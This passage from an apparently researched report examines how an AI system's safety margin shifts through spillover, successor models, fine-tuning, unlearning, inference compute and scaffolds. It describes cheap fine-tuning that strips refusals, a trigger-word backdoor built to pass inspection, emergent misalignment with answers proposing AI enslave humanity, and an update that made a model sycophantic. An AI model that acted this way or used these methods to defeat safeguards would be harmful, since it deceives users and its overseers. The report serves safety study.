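Researchers can test for spillover by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the models Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Both models improved at mathematics. On many tests of coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities, one model got better while the other got worse. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, it improved at coding but not at everything else.

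Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a change in the strategies a model tries. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question.

They also give a simplified mathematical model. For some new task, let *M* be the set of strategies that work, and let *S* be the set that training has favoured most. If π₀ is the original model's probability of choosing a strategy, then after long training the probability of choosing one that works is

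π₀(*S* ∩ *M*)/π₀(*S*).

As an invented example, suppose the original model chooses strategy A 20 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 50 percent, and training favours A and B. If only A works on the new task, the chance of success doubles from 20 to 40 percent (0.2/0.5). If only C works, it falls from 50 percent to zero. The same training can therefore improve one untrained skill and eliminate another. The derivation assumes that training problems have no features in common and that training runs to its limit, so it is better at explaining why the effects differ in direction than at predicting their size.

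Results from other experiments are just as mixed. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse, whereas in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) mathematics and coding each improved the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several answers, and found that practice on mathematics helped them judge code but the reverse effect was small. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that gains spread more readily after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions.

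These results count against the idea that any gain in reasoning spreads to every ability, at least for models of this size. They also count against the assumption that training on chemistry will affect only chemistry. The assistant's owners cannot tell from the training data which other abilities have changed, so they would have to test the forbidden abilities after every round of learning. The experiments did not test persuasion or escape, the abilities that matter most for the assistant's limits.

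### Scores that rise together

Comparisons across many models seem to show much stronger spillover. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined the 96 model configurations on a public leaderboard that had results on all twelve benchmarks as of July 2026. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75 percent, for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but it used data from the same leaderboard operator, so it is not independent confirmation.

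However, a correlation across models does not show that learning one skill produces another. Developers use more data and computing power to improve each new model at many things at once, so scores would rise together even if no skill helped any other. Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5 to about 60 percent.

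Benchmark scores also vary along more than one dimension. Zhu predicted scores on each benchmark from scores on the others, and the predictions were somewhat more accurate with several factors than with one, though some statistical methods gave the opposite result. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models. Yet the correlation between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04, though that figure may be based on very few models.

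For a bounded system, the correlations matter mainly when its model is replaced. A newer general-purpose model that is better at chemistry will probably be better at most other things too, so it is a poor substitute in a system whose safety depends on the model being weak in some areas.

### One name, many systems

A product can seem to learn when its maker has only replaced the model behind it. "Claude", for example, is the name of a series of Anthropic models, each with its own weights. When people say that Claude has become better at programming, they usually mean that Anthropic has released a new model, not that an old one has learned. A chart of rising AI capability therefore compares different models, and we can't infer much from it about how far any one of them would drift if its owner left it alone. But a company that subscribes to a product may receive each new model automatically,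 and its own system then becomes more capable.

AI systems now do much of the work of building these successors. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Its scale, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, AI "leads," which means it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

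The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude takes on a quarter of the tasks but the rest of the work still waits on people's decisions, progress may hardly speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the acceleration itself. METR, which evaluates AI systems, saw internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

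OpenAI similarly reports that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Can AI choose the right experiment?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares research work to a career. New employees carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the middle level by giving AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A second AI model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill from influencing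 the result.

Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

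The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems, but even its lower end is above the best human standard. The model cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Each problem had a quick, reliable score that showed whether an idea was working, which most real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't produce any either, which makes this less of a limitation.

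Models do worse at the judgments expected of senior researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The model Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for the researchers' agreement with one another. This measure is imperfect because the researchers may be wrong about which proposal would succeed. Still, the result suggests that people continue to contribute most by deciding what to work on.

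### Is this self-modification?

A Claude model that writes training code for the next Claude is not modifying itself, because its own weights stay the same. Drexler allows that people may naturally call a process self-modification when new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to treat the whole process as internal to the system. Neither condition holds while a company's staff decide what to train and whether to release it.

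The answer changes if the system is all of Anthropic, including the roughly 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. That larger system is changing the models it runs on, and AI is doing a growing part of the work. Mateusz's division between internal and external causes does not fit this case well, because people modify the system using the system's own labour.

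Stability depends most on whether someone outside the process can reject the successor before it replaces the old model. At AL5, an AI would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no person involved. Replacement would be automatic, and it would make little practical difference whether the new version had the old weights or fresh ones. Faults could also pass from one version to the next. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that under full self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment could compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

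### How fast a margin disappears

Whether owners would notice a system approaching its limit depends partly on whether its abilities grow gradually or in jumps. How growth appears can depend on the measure. TasteVal's compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. But for the same models on the same problems, the quality of the final results, ignoring computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break.

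Short trends can also mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd cautioned that an apparent leap on agentic tasks was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. TasteVal's faster trend draws on several models but covers less than a year.

An ability that seems to appear suddenly may already have been present but unreliable. On a planning task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues' original Qwen model succeeded on 3.8 percent of single attempts, but solved 34 percent of problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. After training on mathematics, these figures rose to 9.9 and 51 percent. A single-attempt test would have made the original model look almost incapable, so allowing many attempts when testing for dangerous abilities can give owners an earlier warning.

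A simple calculation illustrates how long a margin might last. Suppose that people can measure dangerous capability on a single scale, that a system could become *m* times as capable before reaching the upper edge of the safe band, and that capability doubles every *T* months. The margin then lasts

*T* × log₂ *m* months.

A fourfold margin lasts six months if the doubling time is three months, and about 29 months if the doubling time is 14.6 months.

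These numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast. TasteVal measures research efficiency, which may not rise at the same rate as the ability to cause a catastrophe, and the upper edge of the band depends on combinations of abilities. The calculation also applies only to a product whose owner installs each successor. An assistant with frozen weights and a fixed scaffold does not use up its margin on this schedule, however quickly newer models improve. When an owner does upgrade, capability rises in steps. Under the faster assumption, someone who upgrades every six months installs a system four times as capable and uses up the whole margin in a single day, and a test of the old model a week earlier would not reveal the change.

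## What does retraining by people do to a model's limits?

People can change a model after its release. Companies fine-tune existing models on their own documents, and anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it as they like. The danger depends on whether the model has a harmful ability but refuses to use it, or lacks the ability altogether. Retraining removes refusals more easily than it adds abilities, because developers train a model to refuse late, after it has learned most of what it knows. Teaching a model a missing ability takes suitable data and more computing power.

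### Harmless lessons, weaker refusals

People can weaken a model's limits by accident when they fine-tune it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. In a deliberate attack, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 1.8 to 88.8 percent.

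Somewhat newer models hold up no better under retraining. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, retrained all the weights of two models on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3 to 63.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training beforehand helped only a little. For a Llama model first trained on another 10,000 refusals, the share still rose from zero to 59.6 percent.

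The retraining method made a large difference to the unsafe share. LoRA, a method that uses less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. After 100 examples with LoRA, the unsafe share was only 2.4 percent for Llama and 4.5 percent for Qwen. After 5,000 examples, it was 44.8 percent for Llama and 9.1 percent for Qwen.

The LoRA figures are probably the better guide to what a careful owner would see. Retraining all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples cut its score on a four-choice knowledge test from 68.6 to 28.0 percent, barely better than guessing, and an owner would discard that model. With LoRA the score fell only to 65.3 percent, so the model would still seem to work well, even though it answered almost half of the harmful requests.

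Guo and colleagues argue that a retrained model still recognizes harmful requests, but that retraining disrupts a late step that turns recognition into refusal. In the retrained model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew more. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of unsafe answers back to zero. In one model, forcing answers to begin with an apology cut the unsafe share from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without any retraining.

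They also copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the retrained one, which restored 96.9 percent of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word. The repair may also have been quick simply because refusing is easy to learn. But neither objection is evidence that retraining removed the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects.

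*RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially reduced safety, though less than training on harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds the same problem in models that process sound.

### Rehearsing the old lessons

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested the idea that if a model forgets its safety training as it learns something new, methods that reduce forgetting should help. They first taught three small models to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples, half of them harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They then used LoRA to fine-tune each model on mathematics, programming or judging the tone of film reviews. Afterwards, 66.0 percent of harmful requests to Llama-2-7B succeeded when it had been fine-tuned on mathematics, 46.4 percent on programming and 6.2 percent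 on film reviews.

The most reliable remedy, Dark Experience Replay, keeps a small store of safety examples. With each example it also keeps *z*, the scores that the safe model gave to every possible next piece of text. During fine-tuning the model then minimizes

*L* = *L*_task + λ‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖².

Here *L*_task is the error on the new task, *f*(*x*) is the model's current scores on a stored example *x*, and λ sets how much weight the old behaviour gets. The second term grows as the model's responses to harmful requests drift from what they were. With this method, fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests succeeded after training on any of the three tasks. The model solved slightly fewer mathematics problems, 22.0 percent compared with 24.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

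The method still worked when 30 percent of the new training data was harmful, with 4.8 percent of harmful requests succeeding, compared with 84.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. A rival method, which stores no safety examples and only keeps the model's internal states close to their earlier values, failed abruptly as the share of harmful data rose. Harmful requests succeeded 2.7 percent of the time when 10 percent of the data was harmful and 55.6 percent of the time when 20 percent was, so a designer who tested only the lower level would have thought the method safe.

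Rehearsal also makes a model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the rehearsed model refused 14.4 percent of these requests, and the ordinary model refused 1.3 percent.

Alssum and colleagues started with models that had no safety training and did all of that training themselves. Commercial models go through longer and more varied safety training, which may be harder to erase but also harder to preserve by rehearsing a few hundred examples. Rehearsal also depends on the cooperation of whoever retrains the model. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can require it, but someone working with downloaded weights can leave it out.

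### One adaptation after another

Businesses may adapt the same model several times. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and programming in turn, with 5,000 examples of each, and later added finance and general science. Their safety score is the average of three percentages: how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful its answers are, and how free they are of social bias.

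| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Mixing in 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the first three subjects lowered the model's score by 47.8 points, and the drop was similar in all six possible orders of those subjects. Refusals make up a third of the score, so losing all of them would lower it by at most 33.3 points. At least 14.5 points of the drop must therefore have come from worse truthfulness or more bias.

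Over the same three adaptations, the model's average score on tests of medicine, law and programming rose from 38.2 to 62.7. The retraining therefore made the model more capable as well as less cautious, and detecting both changes requires testing its abilities and its refusals.

SafeAnchor uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in which changes to the LoRA weights would most affect safe behaviour. If the columns of a matrix *V* are those directions and *g* is the change that the new subject calls for, the method in its strictest form applies

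*g* − *VV*ᵀ*g*,

which is the same change with its safety-relevant part removed. After each adaptation the system also measures refusals on separate examples, and it retrains the model on safety data if they have fallen more than 5 percent below the original model's level.

Comparing each version with the original is a good choice. If each version were allowed to fall 5 percent below the one before, the total loss could reach about 40 percent after ten adaptations (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Another part of SafeAnchor compares each version only with its predecessor, which may be one reason safety still declined by about two points per subject. At that rate, about 24 adaptations would do as much damage as three ordinary ones.

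Most of these models have between 2 and 8 billion weights and date from 2023 or 2024, and none of the experiments retrained a frontier model of 2026. Guo, Chen and colleagues leave open whether the largest models lose their refusals as easily. Size may not protect them, since Guo, Wu and Yiu cite earlier work in which larger models reverted more strongly to their pre-safety behaviour. The percentages in these studies poorly predict how a current model would respond to retraining, but the results give its owner good reason to repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, even when the training data are harmless.

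### Narrow training, broad change

Retraining can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training never touched. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes and did not mention them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave malicious answers to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Some of the malicious answers proposed that AI enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

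Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns from the intention the examples imply. The retrained models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test that only counted refusals would have found little wrong.

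The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50 percent in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. Both are old models now, but the trend is evidence against expecting more capable models to be safer to retrain.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and also through reinforcement learning. To explain it, they split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. One, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training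 data, and narrow training strengthens a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by finding such a pattern before any narrow training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of personas obscures a more ordinary explanation. They measured how far 822 everyday prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. The farther a prompt was from that data, the less malicious the retrained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average. They also took the internal direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice.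 The second model became worse, which is hard to explain if both had switched to the same evil character.

The correlation is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues report it for the layer of each model where it was strongest. The two accounts also conflict less than the dispute suggests, since one describes what changes inside a model and the other predicts which prompts will reveal the change. Betley and colleagues likewise found more misalignment when questions resembled the training data in form. An owner should therefore test a retrained model on both a standard list of questions and questions that resemble its training examples.

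Wang and colleagues undid the damage from training on insecure code with only 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to doubt such quick fixes. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to fix the model, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, the model could switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour as training continued.

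Other language models wrote most of the harmful training data in this research, so the results may exaggerate the danger to ordinary businesses. When Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. But companies often train on text written by models, and inspecting that text may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model can pass its misalignment to another model through lists of numbers, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

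Emergent misalignment changes what a model tends to do, but these experiments do not show that it adds dangerous abilities. It could still take the laboratory assistant out of bounds if reviewers need the assistant to be honest about its experiments in order to judge them.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

Developers can damage their own models in the same way. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later.

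That May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

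OpenAI could end the damage by reversing the update for everyone within days, because it ran the model on its own computers and had kept the previous version.

### Taking knowledge out

A developer who doesn't want to depend on refusals can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. Most methods seem to hide the knowledge more than they remove it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back most of a model's hazardous abilities. The researchers who ran it concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as training a model to refuse.

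*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) measures how much removed knowledge returns in a model with 7 billion weights, using four-choice questions on biology that could be relevant to weapons. After unlearning, the model answered 26 percent correctly, about what guessing would give. Retraining on 60 examples of the removed material raised this to 63 percent. With a newer defence added to the unlearning, the same retraining brought the score to only 36 percent. The defence helps, but 60 examples are very few, and a determined person would use more.

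### Never learning it

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. A quick search for suspicious terms found nothing in over 90 percent of the documents. The stricter version of the filter removed all the rest, while a milder one used a trained classifier to keep some of them for a late stage of training. The filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

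These models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) of material related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences withstood. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion used in the original training, so retraining on that much text takes little compute compared with building a model.

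Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use dangerous facts supplied in a prompt, as a search tool would supply them. The laboratory assistant reads the scientific literature and the internet as part of its job, so not having learned those facts in training would limit it much less than it would limit a model without those sources.

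In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to go further than filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. To measure durability, they counted how many tokens of medical research text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

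| Method | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering and later unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering and suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering did, and its advantage over filtering grew with model size. Yet 2.09 million tokens of retraining is only about 0.01 percent of the tokens used in that model's original training. These counts are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models with questions about hazardous biology. The standard here was predicting medical prose as well as an unfiltered model, which is easier because a model may reach it by picking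 up the style and vocabulary. Even after much longer retraining, the suppressed model did worse on medical questions than the model trained on filtered documents.

Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, though it affected biology much less than medicine. That would be a real problem for a drug-discovery system, whose useful knowledge is closely related to its dangerous knowledge.

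Both approaches suit knowledge found in recognizable documents. Most of the abilities that Mateusz wanted the laboratory assistant to lack aren't confined to such documents. Persuasion, for example, appears in novels, advertisements, speeches and ordinary letters, and a developer who removed all of these would have little left to train on.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and change it. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, require them to include safety examples when they retrain the model, or withdraw an update that goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can roll back all existing copies once the weights are public. The developer therefore loses the ability to interrupt the model, although whoever runs a copy can still switch it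 off.

The developer of such a model therefore has to measure its margin after seriously trying to retrain it for the dangerous task, with as much data and computing power as a capable misuser could afford. As computing gets cheaper, misusers will be able to afford more retraining of the same published weights, so a model that was well inside the safe band on release could leave it years later.

Developers who keep a model's weights private can still let customers fine-tune it through an online service. They can screen the training data, mix in safety examples, test the result and shut it down. None of these safeguards is certain to work. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2 percent of harmful requests in an ordinary test, but to 63.3 percent when the requests ended with three particular words. An inspector who didn't know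 the words would probably have passed it. But if someone later discovered the deception, the developer could withdraw that version, which is impossible with weights that people have already downloaded.

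## How much more can the same model do with new tools, more computing or new data?

A system can become more capable even if nobody changes its model's weights. Suppose the owners of the laboratory assistant let it work ten times as long on each experiment, connect it to better chemistry software and give it an unpublished collection of test results. The model is the same, but the whole system can do more. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such increases non-model gains because they do not come from a better base model.

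Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind or the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide these gains mainly by their source. Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model works on a task. Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate instructions and similar additions, including fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers did not have, such as classified data or specialized equipment. The sources often combine. For example, an agent that looks for software flaws needs tools to recognize them and a lot of computing power to test thousands of possibilities.

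### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more computing power developers would have needed in training to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

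1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C* to get the compute-equivalent gain.

Toolformer, a small model, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. So on those tests, tools improved the small model more than training it with about 20 times as much compute would have.

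| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Computing per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| An agent that divides up tasks and learns from mistakes | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |

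Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. They put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. An enhancement that cost 0.1 percent as much would cost $50,000, so many more people can afford to enhance a leading model than to train one.

The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model as good at everything as one trained with 20 times the compute. We also can't multiply the gains together, because it is unclear how much the enhancements add when combined. Many of these enhancements have since become standard, so a 2026 model would gain much less from being told to think step by step than a 2022 model did.

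### More computing at run time

A model can use extra computing power to make one long attempt, planning, testing its work and correcting mistakes, or to make many separate attempts from which someone picks the best. Early language models gained little from longer attempts, but reinforcement learning made later models much better at using them.

Goemans and colleagues give two examples of weaker models catching up this way. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it repeatedly combine its own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for answers and checks them.

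For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much the benefit of extra computing depends on the task. They gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow. The table shows the average improvement from going beyond the top of the usual token range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
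|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is better evidence that more computing power sometimes doesn't help, since the models got over 600 times as many tokens there and barely improved. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so the average gain is between one and two problems.

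The scoring was also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the attempts, the model also learned whether each answer was correct. Those conditions suit a hacker, who can see at once whether a break-in has worked, better than the laboratory assistant, because it may take years to learn whether a drug is safe.

The gains matter most for safety in hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened one model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget may underestimate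 each new model by more than it did the last.

Suppose an owner decides that a system must not be able to carry out eight-hour hacking tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon when tested with 2.5 million tokens is a factor of four below that limit. With 50 million tokens, the same model is well over it. If the horizon rises as a constant power of the token budget between those two points, it reaches eight hours at about 21 million tokens, 8.4 times the test budget. If the price of a token halved every year, a user who always spent the same amount of money per task would reach that budget in about three years. The system would then exceed the limit with the same weights, scaffold and spending.

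### The same model in different software

A model's results can also depend heavily on its scaffold. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, gave models 39 tasks that required rerunning the code behind published research. GPT-5.4 completed 51.3 percent of them in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 94.9 percent in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent. Claude Opus 4.6, however, completed every task in CORE-Agent and 82.1 percent in another scaffold, OpenCode. Because the best scaffold can differ between models, a tester has to look for a good one separately for each model.

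*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One ran the model in a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, and the other two made it plan first. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14. The scaffolds also had different web tools, which may explain part of the difference. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 to 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds.

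Small tests can exaggerate the effect of changing a model's scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that doing so moved one model's score by as much as 4 tasks out of 15. When the researchers repeated one of their tests with nothing changed, the score still moved by 2 tasks.

Some of the largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out. The organization behind it, ARC Prize, tests models in a deliberately plain scaffold without tools. Agentpedia's *GPT-5.6 Sol ARC-AGI-3 Agent Harness Guide* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games in that scaffold as 13.3 percent. The score rose to 38.3 percent when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and summarize older material, as described in the company's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s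 AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the plain scaffold and 99.9 percent in one adapted to OpenAI's models. With its reasoning turned off, it still scored 96.7 percent in the adapted scaffold.

These scaffolds may not have given the models any new skill at games. Even a clever player will do badly if they forget every plan after each move, and the adapted software removed that handicap. But a safety test with the same handicap would have underestimated the model just as badly.

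Outsiders can make such improvements after a model's release. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.2 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, then the highest score of any model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model completed every level with an open-source scaffold. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent, so Opus 5 went from below that level to far above it.

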